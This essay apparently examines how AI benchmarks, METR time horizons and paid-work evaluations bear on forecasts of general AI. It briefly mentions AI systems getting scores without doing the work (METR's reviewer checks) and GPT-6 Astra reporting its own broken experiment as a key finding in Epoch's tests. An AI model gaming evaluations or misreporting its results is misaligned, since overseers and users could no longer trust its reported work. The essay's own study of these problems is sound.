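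The AI researcher Jason Wei replied that for many tasks people care only about the exact answer. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found some tasks where, even under smoother scoring, models did no better than guessing until they became good enough at predicting text, and then improved. So strict scoring explains many sudden jumps but probably not all of them.

Strict scoring and partial credit are both useful to forecasters. An engineer can't use a bridge calculation that is 90% right, so the strict score may be the one that matters, but partial credit gives earlier warning that the strict score is about to rise.

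### Moving the goalposts or repairing the measure?

When a benchmark saturates, researchers build a harder one. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) describes a continual need for new tests, because models improve and because test questions probably end up in their training data.

To a sceptic, this looks like moving the goalposts, because someone can always find a task that AI fails, and so a definition of general AI that depends on the latest benchmark can never be met. ARC Prize's record gives this complaint some support. ARC Prize expected AI to need many more moves than people to solve ARC-AGI-3, but Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize is now considering what the next test should measure.

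The argument for replacing a saturated benchmark is that it can no longer measure improvement. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Burnham argues that a benchmark is useful even if AI saturates it on the day of its release, because it turns a vague impression of progress into a number. Akhtar and colleagues add that saturation is good news if the test was valid, because it means AI has mastered the task. On this view, a new benchmark tests something different and does not invalidate the old result.

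Whether someone has changed their standard for general AI depends on what they said beforehand. ARC Prize said at launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that AI had reached AGI, so it can say the same after saturation without changing its standard. But anyone who treated low scores as evidence against general AI has to treat high scores as evidence for it. Suppose a forecaster gives general AI a 20% chance, thinks a system has a 60% chance of failing the test, and would drop to 10% if it failed. To be consistent, the forecaster must rise to 35% if it passes, because 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 35% = 20%.

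Newer benchmarks are designed to avoid a human-level ceiling. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests tasks that no human can yet do, and Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists one such benchmark from September 2026, with 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A wrong answer key is much less of a danger for these problems because a computer checks each proof. But nobody knows how hard the problems are, or whether some are practically impossible, so forecasters have little basis for choosing a threshold.

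Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks on a single scale, so that progress can still be tracked after any one of them saturates. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. The index has no maximum, but it has most of the faults of its component benchmarks, and nobody has established which score would correspond to general AI.

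## What passing a test shows about generality

When AI passes a hard test, people tend to conclude that it has become generally capable. Written out, their reasoning goes like this:

1. People who pass this test can usually do many other things.
2. This system passed the test.
3. So this system can probably do many other things.

Because the first premise is about people and the second is about a machine, the conclusion follows only if abilities are correlated in AI roughly as they are in people, which a single test result can't establish.

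### Why the reasoning works for people

More than a century of evidence supports the first premise for people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and later researchers found the same pattern in almost every kind of mental test. Spearman attributed the pattern to a single general factor that contributes to performance on all of them. Employers rely on this pattern when they use a three-hour exam to hire someone for years of varied work.

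The pattern also depends on how people come to take exams. A doctor who passes a licensing exam has usually spent years on hospital wards, because medical schools require it. A language model can answer the same questions without any clinical experience. People also have limited time to practise, so few can excel at a test by practising only for that test.

A simple model of a test score shows why practice matters:

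score = λ × g + practice + luck

Here g is general ability, λ is how strongly the test depends on it, and practice is the gain from preparing for this test. Suppose λ is 0.8 and the pass mark is 1.6, with g and scores measured in standard deviations from the human average. Someone with no special practice and average luck needs a g of 2 to pass, and about one person in 44 has a g that high. With the same luck, a system whose training on similar questions adds 1.2 to its score can get the same score with a g of only 0.5, a level that nearly a third of people reach.

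### Construct validity

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) treats the capabilities of language models the same way, because nobody can measure reasoning the way they measure height. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) lists several kinds of validity that bear on whether a test measures what it should. The table gives invented examples for a benchmark meant to measure ability at office work.

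| Kind of validity | Question | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the test look like a test of this ability? | It consists of trivia questions |
| Content | Does it cover all the important parts? | Nobody ever changes the instructions halfway through |
| Ecological | Does it resemble the real setting? | Every file the system needs comes attached |
| Predictive | Do scores predict later performance? | Managers have to correct high scorers as often as low scorers |
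| Convergent | Do scores agree with other tests of the same ability? | Models that do well here do badly on other office benchmarks |
| Discriminant | Do scores differ from tests of other abilities? | The ranking of models is the same as on Olympiad mathematics |

The last answer slightly supports the claim that the benchmark measures general ability, and raises doubts only about the claim that it measures office work in particular.

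Deborah Raji and colleagues made an early case against treating any benchmark as a measure of general ability in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world, but has a last door labelled "Everything Else" that leads outside. Raji and colleagues argued that researchers make a similar mistake when they treat scores on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks, as measures of progress in vision or language understanding as a whole. Both are finite collections that particular people put together for particular purposes.

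Bean and colleagues later checked how widespread such problems are. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models, and used an AI model to narrow these to 522. Twenty-nine experts read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

Of these papers, 78% defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 17% chose any of their questions by random sampling from a defined range of tasks, which would allow a reader to generalise from the sample to the range. Just over half of the papers (53%) offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

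The review uses AIME, an American mathematics contest, to show how a test made for people can mislead when given to language models. The contest bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A person who solves them can usually also do the arithmetic with larger numbers, though more slowly. Language models often struggled with larger numbers, so their AIME scores didn't predict how they would do on problems with larger numbers.

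The percentages are approximate, since agreement between two reviewers of the same paper averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The papers date from 2018 to 2024, so they don't include newer benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3. Obscure benchmarks count as much as famous ones.

### Uneven abilities

According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, most benchmarks so far have tested fairly narrow tasks, such as fixing bugs or solving mathematics problems. Even benchmarks of professional work tend to be tidy. On RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems where AI passed the human expert baseline in 2025, a system gets clear feedback and works on one thing at a time. Real AI research involves many things at once and millions of lines of code, so Epoch AI concludes that a high score doesn't mean AI can automate that research.

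Models perform unevenly even across the subjects that benchmarks cover. Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI split the group's Capabilities Index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall and set a record in mathematics, but was three points behind in software engineering. Which model is "more capable" therefore depends on the mix of benchmarks.

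The later GPT-6.2 Astra shows a similar weakness. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked it first on their own benchmark but called it bad at software engineering. They chose the benchmark's 206 tasks from fields where they expect AI to matter most, including chip design and finance, and deliberately left out government and real estate. This selection is reasonable for comparing the best models, but it makes first place on GDPx weak evidence of a model's ability in the rest of the economy.

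### How researchers find a common factor

The best evidence that a test result generalises is that models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) compared models' scores on twelve benchmarks, covering subjects from science to bank customer service. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.79, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks ranked the models identically.

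Factor analysis tests whether one underlying ability could produce such a pattern. The first step is to put every benchmark on the same scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The one-factor model is then

x = λ × g + e

where x is a model's score on a benchmark, g is its position on the common factor, and e is everything specific to that model on that benchmark, including practice and luck. Each benchmark has its own λ, called its *loading*. If the specific parts are unrelated to each other, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings:

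r₁₂ = λ₁ × λ₂

In a one-factor model, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so the loadings can be calculated from the correlations. Suppose benchmarks 1 and 2 correlate at 0.72, 1 and 3 at 0.63, and 2 and 3 at 0.56. Then λ₁² = 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so the first loading is 0.9, and the others are 0.8 and 0.7. With three benchmarks, one factor can nearly always reproduce the correlations. Twelve benchmarks have 66 correlations and only 12 loadings, so one factor may not be able to reproduce them all.

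To decide how many factors to keep, Zhu compared each one's strength with what random numbers would produce in a table of the same size. Only the first factor was stronger. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid work or the use of software tools. Zhu had expected these four to form their own factor, but they didn't.

That result could mean that whatever makes a model good at exams also makes it good at paid work, in which case it is sound to infer generality from tests. But the four "economic" benchmarks may really be exams with a business theme. Correlations among benchmarks can't show which explanation is right.

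The number of factors also depends on the method. Zhu cites two earlier studies, one of which found three factors in 29 models and the other eight in 60. In a second test, Zhu predicted each benchmark's scores from the other eleven. Three factors predicted the economic benchmarks slightly better than one, reducing the average squared error by 0.037 on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1. One factor did better with some prediction methods, so any factors beyond the first add little.

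### What goes into Epoch AI's index

The Capabilities Index approaches the problem from the other end, by assuming that there is a single scale. Its basic formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability. (The e here is the mathematical constant.) A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Software finds the values that best fit all the published scores at once.

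Researchers can compare models that never took the same test by linking them through other models. If an old model and a middle one both took an easy benchmark, and the middle one and a new one both took a hard benchmark, the middle model links the old and new ones. The original version of this method connected 38 benchmarks and 179 models. Epoch AI reports that the estimated capabilities rose in a straight line over time, although the formula doesn't use dates.

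The straight line is useful to forecasters, but it isn't independent evidence of a common factor, because the method gives every model a single number even if the model's abilities are largely unrelated. Evidence of a common factor would have to come from how well that number predicts individual scores.

Small differences in the index also mean little. GPT-6 Astra's score was 166 in September 2026, but Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported 169 in late October. Fable 5.1's score rose from 164 to 166 over the same period. These changes probably came from new benchmark results, and they are as large as the gap between the two models.

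### Could dates or training explain it?

Scores on different benchmarks could be correlated just because newer models are better at nearly everything. Similarly, among children aged 5 to 15, those with bigger feet know more words because they tend to be older.

If two benchmarks have nothing in common except a trend over time, their correlation is the product of their correlations with the release date. If the release date explains 40% of the variation in each, each has a correlation of √0.4 with the date, and their correlation with each other is 0.4. The correlation in Zhu's data is 0.79, well above this, so the release date probably doesn't fully explain it.

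Zhu tested this by removing the part of each score that release date predicted, then repeating the analysis on the remainder. Release date accounted for about half the variation in the first factor. In a version with three factors, the first factor's share of the shared variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Kearns had earlier removed the effect of model size from an older set of scores, which lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. A common factor remained in both cases.

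These adjustments may also remove too much. Newer models benefit from better data and methods, and if these make a model generally more capable, the factor should capture that improvement. The sample is also limited, because its 96 entries include some models more than once, at different reasoning settings.

Shared training targets are harder to rule out than release dates as an explanation for correlated benchmark scores. Two companies could each train a model for twelve benchmarks separately, so that training for one benchmark doesn't help with any other. If one company spends twice as much on each benchmark, its model will do better on all twelve, and the scores will be correlated even though neither model has any general ability. Adjusting for release date wouldn't remove this correlation, because the two models could come out on the same day.

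Tasks that developers had no chance to train on provide better evidence of generality. Mantell and Stewart report on models playing Slay the Spire, a nearly decade-old strategy game, and its 2026 sequel. GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's, which is easier. Its ability therefore doesn't come only from having read about the old game. But top human players win about 85% and 95% respectively, and the sequel is fairly similar to the original.

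### Level on the index, 17 points apart at work

Even a perfect common factor wouldn't show that a system is general. The first step of the analysis sets the average score on every benchmark to zero, whether models typically score 90% or 5%. The factor can therefore show that models better at one task tend to be better at others, but not whether any model is good enough at those tasks. Determining whether a model is good enough requires tasks with a standard to meet.

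Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October 2026 round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt and no human help. The graders used the standards they apply to human work, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

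Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%. Models may have satisfied the easier requirements first, so this score doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the job. All the work would have needed rejection or revision if an employee had submitted it. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but limited the length of their responses so much that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A person who could solve the hardest FrontierMath problems would probably have noticed this mistake, but that expectation is based on experience with people and may not apply to AI models.

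Hong (2026) reported a new round of tests on 17 November in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of the Capabilities Index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch AI's tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. The best result was in data centre analysis, where two Claude models reached contractor level.

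The 17-point gap is less damaging to the idea of a common factor than it looks. Suppose that scores on real work have a standard deviation of 20 points across models and a correlation of 0.8 with the index, which would be very high. For two models with the same index score, the difference in real-work scores would still have a standard deviation of

20 × √(1 − 0.8²) × √2 ≈ 17 points

A gap of this size is therefore unsurprising even if the index is a good general guide. The October results are also broadly consistent with a common factor, because the models near the top of the index did best and open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks. An index can separate strong models from weak ones without helping to choose between the top two.

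Some of the gap may also be chance. If the difference between two models had a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks, the average difference in an 11-task study like October's would have a standard error of 9 points.

The failure to meet the employee standard is the more important result for forecasts of general AI, but it has limits too. All the tasks come from one small research organisation, whose staff also set the standard. A single attempt without feedback is harsher than normal office work, where a new employee can ask a colleague. Before the October round, the researchers also dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably. Removing tasks once AI can do them tends to leave a list on which AI fails everything, as does choosing milestones because they are out of reach.

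A broader job-based measure also shows AI mostly falling short but improving quickly. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the share of freelance projects that the best AI completed acceptably rose from 2.5% to 15.8%.

### What should count as general?

If one test can't establish generality, researchers can test many abilities separately. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide mental ability into ten domains, including mathematics, visual processing and long-term memory storage, each worth 10% of the total score. They scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%.

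The ten domains come from a theory that psychologists built by applying factor analysis to human test scores. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the main flaw in the reasoning about tests, which is to assume that an AI system that is strong in one domain is strong in the others. But they still assume that a list drawn up for people covers everything that matters in a machine. For example, people rarely differ much in whether they notice that their own experiment has failed to run, so psychologists have little reason to test for it.

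A forecaster using this definition should watch the weakest domain rather than the total. The total rose by 30 points in 29 months, and extending that pace gives 100% in early 2029. But both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, so that domain had no trend to extend. A system with full marks in the other nine domains would score 90% and still be unable to remember last week's work. A reader of the article by Hong and colleagues notes that GPT-5's score falls from 57% to about 24% under a scoring method that penalises uneven profiles.

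"Levels of AGI", a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Meredith Morris and colleagues, defines "Competent" as at least as good as the median skilled adult, "Expert" as the 90th percentile and "Virtuoso" as the 99th. A system gets a general rating at a given level only if it reaches that level on most of a wide range of mental tasks, so a chess program can be superhuman as a narrow system and have no general rating.

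This gives a forecaster several dates to predict instead of one, and each needs a list of tasks and a definition of "most". A system that matches the median professional on 60 of 100 tasks is Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but not if it means 90%. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) uses "most" twice in a similar definition, which requires AI to match "most human experts" at "most intellectual tasks" that people do on a computer. Mollick judges that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. He adds that the remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. This also makes them harder to write into a forecasting question.

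Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no level of capability will produce sudden economic effects, because businesses take years or decades to redesign their work around a new technology. An announcement that AGI had arrived would therefore give a company or government no particular reason to act. They think forecasters should predict adoption, productivity and harm directly, rather than when AI will reach a milestone.

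They are persuasive about the economy as a whole, but some thresholds could matter soon after AI crosses them. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments revise their plans if AI automates more than half of AI research or completes several-week software projects by itself. AI companies could adopt such systems within days because they would both build and use them. Neither threshold requires deciding whether the system is AGI.

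Predicting effects directly isn't necessarily easier, either. The AI Digest respondents who did well on most benchmarks for 2025 also forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Most of them expected very rapid progress in AI, yet their median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have produced only $19.2 billion.

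## Breaking work into tasks to set better milestones

A forecaster can ask how much of a field's ordinary work AI can do, instead of when it will reach one famous achievement. Researchers list the tasks that make up the work, test AI on a sample of them, and base the milestone on the overall result, for example "AI completes 80% of the tasks that an insurance office handles". If the sample is random, the result applies to the rest of the list. With 200 sampled tasks and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way.

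The tasks on the list need weights. Suppose a clerk's day consists of ten three-minute emails and one seven-hour report. An AI that can write only the emails can do 91% of the tasks, but those tasks take up only 7% of the clerk's working time.

An average also may not show how much scores vary between kinds of task. AI that completes 75% of every kind of task has the same average as AI that completes all the tasks in half the kinds and 50% in the others, but only the second can take over some kinds of work completely. A milestone can instead require a minimum score for each kind of task, but its date then depends on the last kind to reach its minimum, as in the Metaculus questions with several conditions.

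### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of this type comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person. An AI system's *time horizon* is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR collects more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result.
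2. It pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.
3. The AI system attempts each task six times. Reviewers check for runs in which it got the score without doing the work.
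4. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task.

The curve is logistic, like the one for benchmark scores over time, but with the logarithm of task length on the horizontal axis:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the task length, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is 50%. Each doubling of t lowers the log-odds of success by b.

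To find the 80% horizon, set P to 0.8. The log-odds are then ln 4, or 1.39, so the task has to be 1.39/b doublings shorter than h. With b = 0.6 that is 2.3 doublings, or a factor of five. A system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have these horizons at other success rates:

| Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 1.3 hours |
| 99% | 5 minutes |

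All four describe the same system. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

The required success rate affects headline figures more than forecast dates. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays a milestone by 2.3 doublings, or about eight months.

People often misread the measure. A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the system works, and AI is typically several times faster than people on tasks it completes. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed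 at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows which third a task falls into can predict the result much better than someone who knows only the 50% average.

### Longer horizons, weaker measurements

By March 2025 the leading model's 50% horizon was about an hour. In METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They add in the full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

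METR had been running out of long tasks, and in May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. The new set includes much longer ones, but timing people on them is slow and expensive. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. This makes the horizon harder to interpret for the longest tasks, where it now depends largely on estimates instead of measured times.

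In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, treating the human task times as uncertain. METR's average leaves out failed human attempts, which makes tasks look quicker than they are, and accounting for them raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same number does not change how fast they double. At 3.6 months per doubling, even a factor of 2.3 would shift the date of a milestone by only about four months.

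The trend is less reliable if the error changes with task length. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If METR did, long tasks look shorter than they are, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

Changing the task list can also change the trend. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the growth rate from tenfold a year to 17-fold. November's estimate of 3.6 months, about 110 days, is close to the earlier 109, although it covers a later period and different tasks.

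Statistical methods matter more as AI completes more of the tasks on the list. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in fitting the curve. Correcting it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on those of earlier models.

Doubling an AI system's time horizon may not represent the same gain in capability at every length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Forecasters who extend the trend from 27 hours to a working month assume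 that difficulty doesn't rise steeply in between, and few long tasks exist to check this.

A short task list also makes targeted training easier. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had only six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, most of them from cybersecurity contests, and suggests that a company could raise its models' time horizon by training on such contests. The list would then have the same weakness as a single emblematic task, but fewer people would notice it.

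### Forecasting the time horizon

In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, respondents forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. This exceeded the public's median forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

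November's results probably exceeded all three. If success falls with task length as in the example above, 27 hours at 50% success corresponds to about 5.4 hours at 80%. The conversion is rough, and the new tasks differ from the ones forecasters saw.

The experts' forecast for 2026 also fits badly with their forecast that AI would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December implies a doubling about every seven months. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes another 1.2 doublings, and the 2030 date leaves three or four years for that, or around three years per doubling. It would be odd for a typical expert to expect progress to slow suddenly to about a fifth of its earlier pace, although some may have expected it to stall, and medians from separate questions needn't fit together exactly. It seems more likely that people answered the 2026 question by looking at the chart and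 the eight-hour question by asking themselves when AI would be able to do a day's work.

People close to the data have also been too cautious. On 14 January 2026, a researcher made forecasts about AI for the rest of the year. A month later, having since joined METR, the researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the forecasts on software engineering were "much too conservative".

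METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters to find out whether a long horizon helps forecasters predict what happens next. They asked for the chance that AI progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029, and how that answer would change after particular test results. If AI beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median would rise from 8% to 18%, which multiplies the odds by 2.5, but the experts' median would barely change, from 20% to 20.5%. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, since many already expected it.

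These medians come from only 18 people, so a few different answers could change them. But success on a milestone is weak evidence when everyone expects it, and time horizons have grown so fast that people can come to expect AI to pass a sensible threshold within a year of it being set.

### Sampling work that somebody paid for

METR's tasks are about software, and researchers wrote or chose them to be easy to score. Two other groups based their tasks on paid work in many occupations, and published within about a month of each other in autumn 2025.

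To build *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI picked 44 mostly computer-based occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. They asked experienced professionals to turn their own work into 1,320 tasks, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. A task took a professional about seven hours on average. Other professionals from the same occupation compared the AI's work with a human's, without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 48% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

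For the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI bought 240 projects from freelancers, each with the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's delivered work. The projects include architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. They took the freelancers 29 hours on average, with a median of about 11. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best AI's score on the index rose from 2.5% at launch to 15.8%.

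So within weeks, one measure had AI close to professional level and the other had it failing almost everything. Both can be right.

Length accounts for some of the difference. An average freelance project takes as long as four GDPval tasks. If an AI had to do four parts of that length acceptably, with an independent 48% chance on each, it would finish the whole project about 5% of the time, which is already close to 2.5%. This is a rough comparison, because the parts of a real project aren't independent and "won or tied" isn't the same as "acceptable".

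The required files also differ. GDPval tasks mostly call for a document, a spreadsheet or slides, which language models produce easily. Many freelance projects call for a video, a 3D model or a working game, and a system that writes an excellent report may be unable to check whether its own animation looks right.

A score of 50% also means different things on the two scales. In a blind comparison between two equally good professionals, each would win about half the time, so a GDPval score near 50% means parity. The Remote Labor Index uses the freelancer's work as the standard for acceptance, so AI as dependable as the freelancers would score far above 50%. The milestone "AI reaches 50% on a test of paid work" therefore represents a very different level of capability depending on the test.

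### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

A company can also measure AI on the work that its own staff give it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. Both length and type of task matter:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
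| Monitoring training runs | | 79% |
| Writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users | | 25% |

The longer band comes from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), which adds that the lengths are estimates of human effort.

METR's formula can turn these percentages into a rough time horizon. Placing every task at the middle of its band gives lengths of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, one doubling apart. In the October results, the log-odds were −0.16 at the shorter length and −0.62 at the longer, so b, the drop per doubling, is about 0.46. This gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes.

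That is far below METR's 27 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes this comparison at 80% success. He estimates that the horizons estimated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those for the same models' work inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those inside Google.

His argument strongly supports the direction of the gap, but some of the gap's size comes from extrapolation. One of his comparisons gives the leading models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which he inferred from scores on other benchmarks. METR's nearly identical figure of 27 hours is for 50% success, so its 80% equivalent is probably closer to five hours. That is still about twenty times the 16 minutes calculated above.

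An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete. If a fifth of the requests were too vague or depended on a broken system, no agent could succeed more than 80% of the time, and the 80% horizon would fall to zero however well the agent did on the rest. Naam discusses impossible tasks in his reply to critics. METR can remove a broken task from its set, but a working researcher discovers that a request made no sense only after somebody has tried it.

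The choice of success rate also affects the trend here. Applying the same calculation to the March figures gives horizons of about 51 minutes at 50% and 13 minutes at 80%. In seven months the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, a doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon grew by less than a third. The 80% figures are uncertain because they lie far outside the two bands. Still, forecasters could cite the same data as evidence of rapid progress or as evidence that reliability has hardly improved.

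Success rates also depend on whether tasks completed with human help count. In September, OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. Counting those successes would give a rate more than double the unaided rate for that period. None of these percentages account for cost. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 of agent computing a day, so a milestone with a cost limit, like LEAP's definition of AGI, could come later than one without.

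The type of task seems to matter more than its length. In October, doubling the length lowered the success rate by 11 points, while going from monitoring to serving code lowered it by 54. Some of that 54-point drop may be due to length, if monitoring tasks are shorter. But agents would succeed on 68% of a list that was four-fifths monitoring and one-fifth serving code, and on 36% of a list with the reverse mix. The same agents would therefore pass a 50% milestone on the first list and fail it on the second.

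### Rating tasks by what they demand

Researchers can try to describe what makes a task hard instead of relying on its length, which may be a crude measure of difficulty. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 scales for the demands a task can make, including attention, logical reasoning, knowledge of particular fields and how unusual the task is. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. They had GPT-4o rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales, and compared the ratings with the results of 15 language models.

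This gives each model a profile of abilities instead of a single score. A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, much as its time horizon is the task length at which it does so. Zhou and colleagues could then use the demands of a new question to predict whether a particular model would get it right, even for kinds of task missing from the prediction method's training data.

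In a hypothetical example, a task needs level 4 knowledge and level 3 planning. One model has level 5 knowledge and level 2 planning, and another has level 4 in both. An average score on knowledge questions could rank the first model higher, but only the second is likely to do the task.

Defining milestones by the demands of a task lets researchers replace the questions without changing the target. A forecast that AI will succeed at half of all tasks with a level 4 demand for planning doesn't depend on any particular list, so leaked questions are less of a problem. The weakness is that somebody has to write the scales. Most of the questions came from existing benchmarks and are short, and an AI model, GPT-4o, did the rating. However carefully it applied the scales, the ratings would miss any demand that never arises in a short question, such as remembering what a client disliked last month.

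### Tidy tasks and the work between them

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of any job. Its human testers start each task without background, like new employees, so someone who knows the project would be faster. The tasks are also "cleaner" than ordinary work. Agents did worse on messier tasks in METR's original study, and in later work their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole product instead of running an automatic check. Yet METR's chart of these horizons is popular because people read it more broadly. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share it to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the world's office work.

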